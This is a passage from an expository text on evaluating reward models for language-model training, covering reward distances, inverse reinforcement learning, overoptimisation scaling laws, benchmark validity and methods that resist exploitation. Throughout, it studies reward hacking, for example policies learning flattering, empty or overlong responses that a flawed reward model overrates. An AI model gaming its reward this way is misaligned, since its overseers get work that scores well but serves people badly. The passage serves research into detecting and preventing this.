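EPIC needs distributions over states and actions and a coverage distribution over transitions, but no reference policy or β. Gleave and colleagues tested how much the coverage distribution matters in a maze where the agent has to go round a wall to reach a goal. They designed a misleading reward, Mirage, which equals the true one except that it gives an even larger reward at a spot far from the goal. They compared Mirage with a reward learned from preferences.

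| Source of the transitions | EPIC distance, Mirage | EPIC distance, learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| Random actions | 0.017 | 0.069 |
| An expert | 0.00005 | 0.100 |
| A mixture of both | 0.397 | 0.057 |

Only the mixture visits the misleading spot often enough to rank the two rewards correctly. Agents trained on Mirage earned an average true return of −30.4, compared with −5.57 for agents trained on the learned reward and −5.19 for those trained on the true one. Gleave and colleagues prove that a small EPIC distance limits how much true reward an agent can lose by optimising the wrong reward. But the limit grows with the mismatch between the coverage distribution and the transitions that the best policies make, and there is no limit if those policies make a transition that the distribution leaves out.

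Broad coverage can also make the comparison less reliable. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) objects that EPIC's standard form evaluates the learned reward on transitions outside its training data, where its values are often inaccurate. Its alternative, DARD, uses the environment's transition probabilities to avoid much of this problem.

*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) defines a family of distances that also use the transition probabilities and have stronger guarantees. A STARC distance is zero exactly when two rewards put all policies in the same order. It gives both an upper and a lower limit on the worst-case loss, as a share of the gap between the best and worst policies. Skalse and colleagues prove that EPIC gives no such upper limit. Across 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments, the correlation between distance and actual loss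 was 0.856 for a STARC distance, 0.782 for DARD and 0.778 for EPIC.

Anyone using a STARC distance still has to choose how to weight the transitions. Skalse and colleagues show that any two distances with both guarantees agree to within constant factors, but two such distances can still rank similar rewards differently. In their experiment, changing the formula for size from squared to absolute values raised the correlation to 0.873. For a language model, each transition just adds a token to the text, but weighting the transitions is not trivial because almost all possible texts are gibberish.

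These distances also differ from relative entropy in which rewards they treat as equivalent. Suppose the true reward is 1 for A and 0 for B and C, and a learned reward doubles all three. EPIC and STARC give a distance of zero. But under the reference policy of 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3 with β = 1, doubling the reward raises A's probability from 0.80 to 0.92, and the relative entropy is 0.064 nats. Ignoring scale makes sense if the agent will optimise without restraint, or if engineers will retune β for each reward model. If β is fixed, changing the scale changes the agent's behaviour.

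X and Y show a drawback of ignoring scale. EPIC can't compare either with the true reward, because a correlation with a constant is undefined. A STARC distance that uses the same formula for scaling and for distance puts both at a distance of 1 from the true reward, and would do so even if the overrated response scored only 0.001 too high.

### Inferring a reward from behaviour

All these comparisons assume that we know the true reward, or at least have people's choices as a substitute. Inverse reinforcement learning tries to recover a reward from what people do. Gleave and colleagues call this problem inherently underconstrained, because many rewards lead to the same behaviour. A reward of zero everywhere is consistent with any behaviour, because it makes every policy equally good.

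Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) applied Jaynes's rule to this problem in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They describe behaviour by features, such as the length of a driver's route, and look for the highest-entropy distribution over behaviour that matches the average features of the demonstrations. When actions have predictable results, the probability of each route is proportional to the exponential of a weighted sum of its features, just as the die's probabilities were powers of a number. They interpret the weighted sum as the reward. The method maximises the entropy of the behaviour. Gleave and colleagues describe it as choosing the reward with the highest entropy, but a reward has no entropy.

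This gives a definite answer by fixing the reference policy and β, which the demonstrations leave open. Suppose a commuter takes route A on 50% of days, B on 30% and C on 20%. With a uniform reference policy and β = 1, her rewards for A and B are 0.916 and 0.405 higher than for C. With β = 2, these differences double. If we instead assume she takes the routes in these proportions out of habit, and use that habit as the reference policy, all three rewards are equal. The data determine only the sum of r/β and log π_ref, up to a constant, so a change in one term can offset a change in the other.

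The data do not determine even the sign of β. If β = −1, the formula describes someone who tends to choose what she likes least, and the same data imply that C is her favourite route.

### Preferences and mistakes

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018), Mindermann and Armstrong extended this ambiguity to every possible kind of irrationality. They explain someone's behaviour with a reward and a planner, which is any rule, good or bad, for turning a reward into behaviour. They show that behaviour never uniquely determines this pair. The commuter might pursue her reward sensibly, have the opposite reward and consistently act against it, or have no preferences and a planner that picks routes in fixed proportions.

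Mindermann and Armstrong argue that preferring the simplest explanation, for example the one with the shortest program, doesn't solve this problem. A program that contains a planner and a reward can produce the behaviour by running the planner on the reward, so it can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour alone. But we can turn that shortest program into a planner and a reward by adding a few lines, for instance by treating it as a planner that ignores its reward. Degenerate explanations like this are therefore about as simple as any explanation can be. A true account of someone's values and biases is probably longer, because it contains information that the behaviour doesn't reveal.

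The argument is less decisive about the perverse explanation, which differs from the sensible one by little more than two minus signs. If the minus signs add 10 bits, a prior that halves with each extra bit favours the sensible explanation by about 1,000 to 1. This ratio depends on the programming language, and more data can't correct a bad choice of language because both explanations predict the same behaviour.

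Critics reply that the same argument would imply that scientists can't find the right laws of physics. We could also divide a description of the universe into laws and initial conditions in absurd ways, yet scientists seem to find the right laws by looking for simple ones. Defenders can answer that physicists want predictions, so a strange division does little harm if its predictions are correct. But engineers want to move the reward from the human planner to a much more capable one, so they need the division itself to be right. Some people also doubt that human behaviour comes from anything like a reward. If they are right, there is no true division to find.

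Mindermann and Armstrong conclude that we need simple normative assumptions, which observation alone can't supply. Reward models already rely on such an assumption, because the Bradley–Terry formula treats people as choosing the better response apart from random noise. Any systematic mistake then becomes part of the reward. If two answers are equally good but labellers choose the longer one 62% of the time, the reward model with the lowest relative entropy to their choices scores the longer answer 0.5 points higher.

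Li and colleagues try to remove such errors by adding a term to the training loss that penalises the mutual information between the reward model's internal representation of the responses and an attribute such as length, flattery or formatting. Mutual information is the relative entropy of a joint distribution to the product of its marginal distributions, so it is zero when the two quantities are independent. They report that this reduces the targeted biases and improves the language models trained on the resulting rewards. But someone first has to decide that length is a bias, because the comparisons would look the same if people just liked longer answers.

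## Does a reward model that scores well stay good when it is optimised?

A reward model that overrates long answers does little harm if engineers use it only to predict people's choices. But if they train a language model on its scores, the language model learns to write long answers. Many researchers therefore think we should judge a reward model by the policy that training on it produces.

*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (Wen, Lou et al., 2024) expresses this as regret, which compares a trained policy with all the policies within some fixed relative entropy of the reference policy. Regret is the gap between the trained policy's average true reward and the highest that any of these policies achieves, divided by the gap between the highest and the lowest. It runs from 0 to 1, and lower is better. On this view, a low log loss is useful only if it predicts low regret.

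### Rare errors

Suppose a language model's ordinary responses to a prompt all have a true reward of 0, but one response in 10,000 is flattering and empty, with a true reward of −3. A reward model scores the ordinary responses correctly but scores the empty one 10.

If engineers test the reward model on pairs of responses from this language model, about one pair in 5,000 includes the empty response. The relative entropy of people's choices to the reward model's prediction is 9.3 nats on such a pair, but 0.0019 nats averaged over all pairs.

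With β = 1, the induced policy multiplies the empty response's probability by exp(10) before normalising, so it produces that response 69% of the time. The average true reward falls from about 0 to −2.1. The relative entropy of this policy to the one the true reward induces is 7.8 nats, about 4,000 times the average error in predicting choices.

Log loss weights each response by how common it was when engineers collected the comparisons, but training then made the empty response nearly 7,000 times as common. If no response could become more than ten times as likely, the average error per response could grow at most tenfold. A limit on relative entropy doesn't guarantee this, because it restricts only the average log ratio between the policies before and after training, so a few rare responses can still become far more likely.

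### Heavy tails

In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) worked out how badly optimising a reward model can go wrong. (Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target.) They treat a reward model's score as the true quality of a response plus an error, and study the case where the error has a heavy tail, meaning that the chance of an error above t shrinks more slowly than any exponential as t grows.

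Suppose the reward model's error exceeds t with probability 1/t³ under the reference policy. The reference policy then produces a response with an error above 1,000 once in a billion times. Raising the share of these responses to 1% increases the average score by about 15 points, with a relative entropy to the reference policy of only 0.15 nats. With a threshold of a million and a share of one in 100,000, the score rises by the same amount, but the relative entropy is only 0.0003 nats. This second policy behaves like the reference policy 99.999% of the time, so it is no better than the reference policy unless true quality also takes extreme values.

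If the error has an exponential tail, exceeding t with probability e⁻ᵗ, the same two changes raise the score by 10 points, and each has a relative entropy of about 10 nats. Kwa and colleagues prove that with a light tail like this one, a small relative entropy always means a small rise in the average score.

Showing that true quality rises also requires the error to be independent of quality. The induced policy multiplies each response's probability by exp(quality/β) × exp(error/β). If quality and error are independent and the average of exp(error/β) is finite, normalisation cancels the error's effect on the distribution of quality. The responses are then as good as if the reward model made no errors, and lowering β keeps improving them. If the error has a heavy tail, that average is infinite for every β, so no induced policy exists.

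Independence is a strong assumption, and the empty response violates it because the large error belongs to a bad response. Errors can cause trouble even if they average zero at every level of quality. In an example adapted from Kwa and colleagues, quality follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The reward model is exact for responses with quality above 1 or below −1, but its errors for the rest have a standard deviation of 2. Nearly all the responses with extreme scores are then mediocre ones with a large error, and as we raise the score threshold, the average quality of the responses that pass levels off at 1.

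Kwa and colleagues also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models. They found that the scores of 16,000 responses from a chat model roughly followed a bell curve, then searched for text that the larger reward model would overrate. The best text they found was so unlikely that producing it 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of 13.35 nats, and it would raise the average score by less than 0.03 points. These results are reassuring about those two models, though a stronger search might find worse cases. They conclude that the KL penalty alone can't explain why training on flawed reward models has worked so far.

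### The rise and fall of the gold reward

Human comparisons are expensive, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people and called its scores the gold reward. They trained smaller reward models on comparisons that the large model had labelled, optimised a language model against each smaller model, and measured how the gold reward changed.

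They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes n responses and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. The relative entropy of best-of-n to the original policy has a simple formula. If u is the fraction of responses that score below a given one, u is uniform under the original policy and has density nuⁿ⁻¹ after the selection. The average of log(nuⁿ⁻¹) under this new density is

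log n − (n − 1)/n.

This is exact if no two responses tie and an upper bound otherwise. It comes to 1.8 nats for the best of 16 and 5.9 for the best of 1,000, so best-of-n stays fairly close to the original policy.

Writing d for the square root of the relative entropy, Gao and colleagues found that these curves fit the gold reward well:

best-of-n: d(a − b d)

reinforcement learning: d(a − b log d)

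The constants a and b depend on the reward model. If a = 1 and b = 0.2, the best-of-n curve peaks at d = 2.5, or 6.25 nats, which is reached by choosing the best of about 1,400 responses. At 25 nats, all the improvement has gone. The reward model's own score keeps rising, so it is impossible to tell from that score alone when to stop.

Gao and colleagues found weak evidence for their guess that two reward models with the same held-out log loss are equally robust to optimisation, whatever their size and amount of training data. This gives some support to ranking reward models by log loss. However, all of these reward models learned from the same kind of data, so their errors may have been unusually similar.

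Relative entropy did less well as a measure of how hard someone has optimised, because reinforcement learning moved the policy much further in relative entropy than best-of-n did for the same change in gold reward. A KL penalty had about the same effect on the gold reward as stopping early, though Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their settings. The same rise and fall occurs with DPO and similar methods. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the reinforcement learning curve to results from these methods, using GPT-4's judgements in place of a gold reward.

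How far can training safely go with a given amount of preference data? Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, study a model in which the gold rewards of possible responses are independent draws from a bell curve with standard deviation s. If there are M comparisons, a fraction p of responses suits any given prompt, and the policy stays within K nats of the reference, they prove that the average gain in gold reward is at most

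s √( 2 min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } ).

The limit from the data arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, about 2pM of them suit the prompt, and the data provide no information about the rest. The formula follows from how slowly the maximum of many draws from a bell curve grows with the number of draws. If p = 1, going from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises this limit by only 24%.

In experiments by Aouad and colleagues, a reward model with 70 billion parameters supplied the gold reward. For smaller reward models trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, the peak gold reward grew roughly like √(log M), although log M fitted almost as well for the smallest model (R² of 0.990 against 0.992). They recommend letting K grow like log(pM), but they don't say how to measure p in practice, and their experiments stopped at the best of 8,192 responses, or about 8 nats. The experiments are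 therefore better evidence about the value of more data than about where to set the limit on relative entropy.

### Do benchmarks predict the trained policy?

Most benchmarks for reward models report accuracy, the share of comparisons that a model gets right. To test whether accuracy predicts regret, Wen and colleagues trained ten reward models on data with different proportions of flipped labels, then treated each in turn as the gold reward and compared the other nine against it. They optimised one policy for the gold reward and another for one of the other reward models, and divided the second policy's improvement in gold reward by the first's. The correlation between accuracy and this ratio was 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.64 for PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method. But reward models with similar accuracy could produce policies of quite different quality.

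The most informative test pairs for PPO compared a very good response with a middling one, while those for best-of-n compared a middling response with a poor one. A possible explanation is that PPO moves the policy further, so more of its choices are among responses that are already good.

*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found a negative correlation between top reward models' scores on RewardBench, the first widely used benchmark, and the quality of the policies they produced. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) introduced a harder successor with 1,865 prompts, in which a reward model usually has to pick the one correct response out of four. Across 113 reward models, scores on the new benchmark had a correlation of 0.87 with performance in best-of-16 sampling.

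The results were different with reinforcement learning, when Malik and colleagues used 17 of the reward models to train a language model with PPO. Reward models from the same family as the language model all led to about the same result, although their benchmark scores ranged from 49.8 to 68.5. Reward models that started from a different language model did much worse, and some with top benchmark scores hardly improved the policy. Malik and colleagues therefore advise engineers to copy the recipe of a high-scoring reward model, starting from their own language model, instead of downloading the top-scoring reward model.

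*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) similarly reports that three of its reward models did about equally well in best-of-n, but two of them quickly made the policy worse under PPO. A good best-of-n result is therefore weak evidence that a reward model will work well in reinforcement learning.

A reward model can also fail when engineers use it to select training data. If they keep the top 30% of responses across all prompts, adding a constant to all of one prompt's scores does matter, because it changes which responses they keep. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, found that the reward model with the highest accuracy within prompts selected a lower-rated set than one trained to get each prompt's average score right.

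### Accurate but slow to teach

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows that even an accurate reward model can train a policy slowly. Reinforcement learning makes a response more likely when its reward is above the policy's average. If all the likely responses have almost the same reward, the policy hardly changes, even if the reward model ranks every pair correctly. The paper proves that the time needed for a given improvement grows at least as fast as the reward variance to the power −1/3, so a thousandfold smaller variance raises this minimum time tenfold.

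In their main experiment, they trained a language model with 2.8 billion parameters on several reward models and used an existing reward model as the gold standard. They first put all the rewards on a common scale, because doubling every reward quadruples the variance. The table shows some of the reward models.

| Reward model | Variance on the policy's responses | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on other models' responses |
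|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the policy's own responses | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained on an even mixture | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained on other models' responses | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Gold reward with the gaps reduced | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| Gold reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

The policy improved much more slowly when trained with the perfectly accurate model with reduced gaps than with the less accurate ones. After one pass through the data, the increase in gold reward had a correlation of 0.83 with variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own responses. The negative correlation is due in large part to the artificial model with reduced gaps. An average of variance and accuracy had a correlation of 0.94 with the increase, higher than either measure alone.

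A lower relative entropy does not guarantee faster learning, even though log loss penalises gaps that are too small and accuracy ignores them. The gold reward has a relative entropy of zero to itself, yet for the first couple of passes, a policy trained on it improved more slowly than one trained on one of the imperfect models. Over longer training, the gold reward of policies trained on imperfect models levelled off sooner and sometimes fell. Variance thus affects how fast a policy improves, while errors affect how good it eventually becomes, and engineers with a small training budget may reasonably care more about speed.

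The variance also depends on the policy. Razin and colleagues trained several language models with four public reward models, and the best reward model differed from one language model to another. This makes it hard to justify a single ranking of reward models for reinforcement learning.

### Judges that reason

Newer reward models are often language models that read two responses and state which is better. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) compares judges of this kind that reason before answering with ones that answer at once, when used to train language models to write stories. The gold standard was a judge with 32 billion parameters, trained on Reddit votes.

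The reasoning judges were more accurate on a fixed test set at every size. But the judges that answered immediately produced the better policy in seven of eight matched settings, with an average lead of 126 Elo points across all eight. (In Elo, the chess rating system, a lead of this size means winning about two-thirds of comparisons.) More training could also make a reasoning judge more accurate but less effective for training a policy. A version with 79.2% accuracy led to a better policy than a later version with 82.3%.

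The gold judge is a model that answers at once, from the same family as the others, so it may share the preferences of the judges that won. When Raychev and colleagues asked a different judge to compare 80 pairs of stories, it preferred the winning method's story in only 42. In one setting, 94% of the winning method's stories opened with the same line. The study clearly shows that accuracy on a fixed test set can mislead, but it doesn't settle which type of judge to use.

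### Reward models designed to resist optimisation

In *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025) propose InfoRM to try to make reward models harder to exploit. InfoRM compresses each response into a short internal code. Training maximises the mutual information between the code and people's preferences and minimises that between the code and the text, in the hope that the code will drop irrelevant features. They also found that responses which exploit the reward model tend to have codes far from those of the original language model's responses. They use that distance as a warning sign of exploitation, and as a penalty in place of the usual KL penalty when training the language model.

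With GPT-4 as the judge, policies trained on InfoRM consistently did better than those trained on a standard reward model, and adding the new penalty improved them further. GPT-4 also classified responses as exploiting the reward model or not, so these results partly measure agreement with GPT-4. Li and colleagues, whose own method penalises named biases such as length, object that compression alone can't guarantee that any particular bias is removed. That seems right, since length helps predict people's choices, and a code that keeps whatever predicts those choices will tend to keep information about length.

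Bayesian reward models address this problem by modelling uncertainty about the reward. An ideal one would score each response by its average true reward given the comparison data, under a correct prior. A step in Aouad and colleagues' proof shows that any policy engineers choose from that data alone would then have, on average, exactly the true reward that the scores predict.

For example, suppose the true rewards of 1,000 responses follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and we measure each with an independent error of the same size. The highest measurement averages 4.6, but the true reward of that response averages only 2.3. A Bayesian would halve every measurement, which gives the right estimate on average. If some measurements are noisier than others, the Bayesian shrinks those more, which can change which response ranks highest.

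Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026) build an approximate version in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*. They write each reward as a sum of products of non-negative hidden factors, and add to the training loss the relative entropy of the fitted distributions over these factors with respect to a prior. They report less over-optimisation than with strong existing methods. But the guarantee for a correct prior doesn't carry over, because they chose their prior because it is standard for this type of model and favours solutions with few active factors.

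Some engineers avoid the problem by not using a learned reward. Qiying Yu and colleagues dropped the KL penalty in DAPO, a 2025 system for training language models to solve maths problems. A program checks the final answer, so there is no learned reward model to exploit. They also argued that a model has to move far from its starting point to learn long chains of reasoning. Nobody has a program that can check stories or advice this way, and even in maths, checking only the final answer gives full marks to a correct answer reached by bad reasoning.

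### Choosing a reward model

Engineers with several candidate reward models can briefly train a policy on each, keeping every policy within the same relative entropy of the reference policy, and then ask people to compare the resulting responses. They can rank the candidates by regret without knowing the best achievable reward, because that reward is the same for all of them and cancels, just as the entropy of the true distribution cancels when we compare log losses.

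The same responses make a much better test set for log loss. In the empty-response example, 43% of pairs drawn from the optimised policy would contain one empty and one ordinary response, and the average error would be 4.0 nats instead of 0.0019. A few dozen comparisons would be enough to expose this error. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) goes further by continually updating the reward model on the policy's responses during training.

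Drawing many responses from the reference policy and reweighting them by exp(reward/β) approximates the induced policy without any training, so it takes less compute. Aouad and colleagues did this with 8,192 responses per prompt. The method can't find errors on responses that never appear in the sample, and a sample of that size would miss the empty response 44% of the time.

The test also has to last as long as the real training. In one of Raychev and colleagues' comparisons, the policy trained by a specially trained reasoning judge peaked at 803 Elo points and then fell to 501. By then, a policy trained by the same judge without the special training had reached 542. Engineers who stopped the test at the peak would have picked the judge that did worse in the end.
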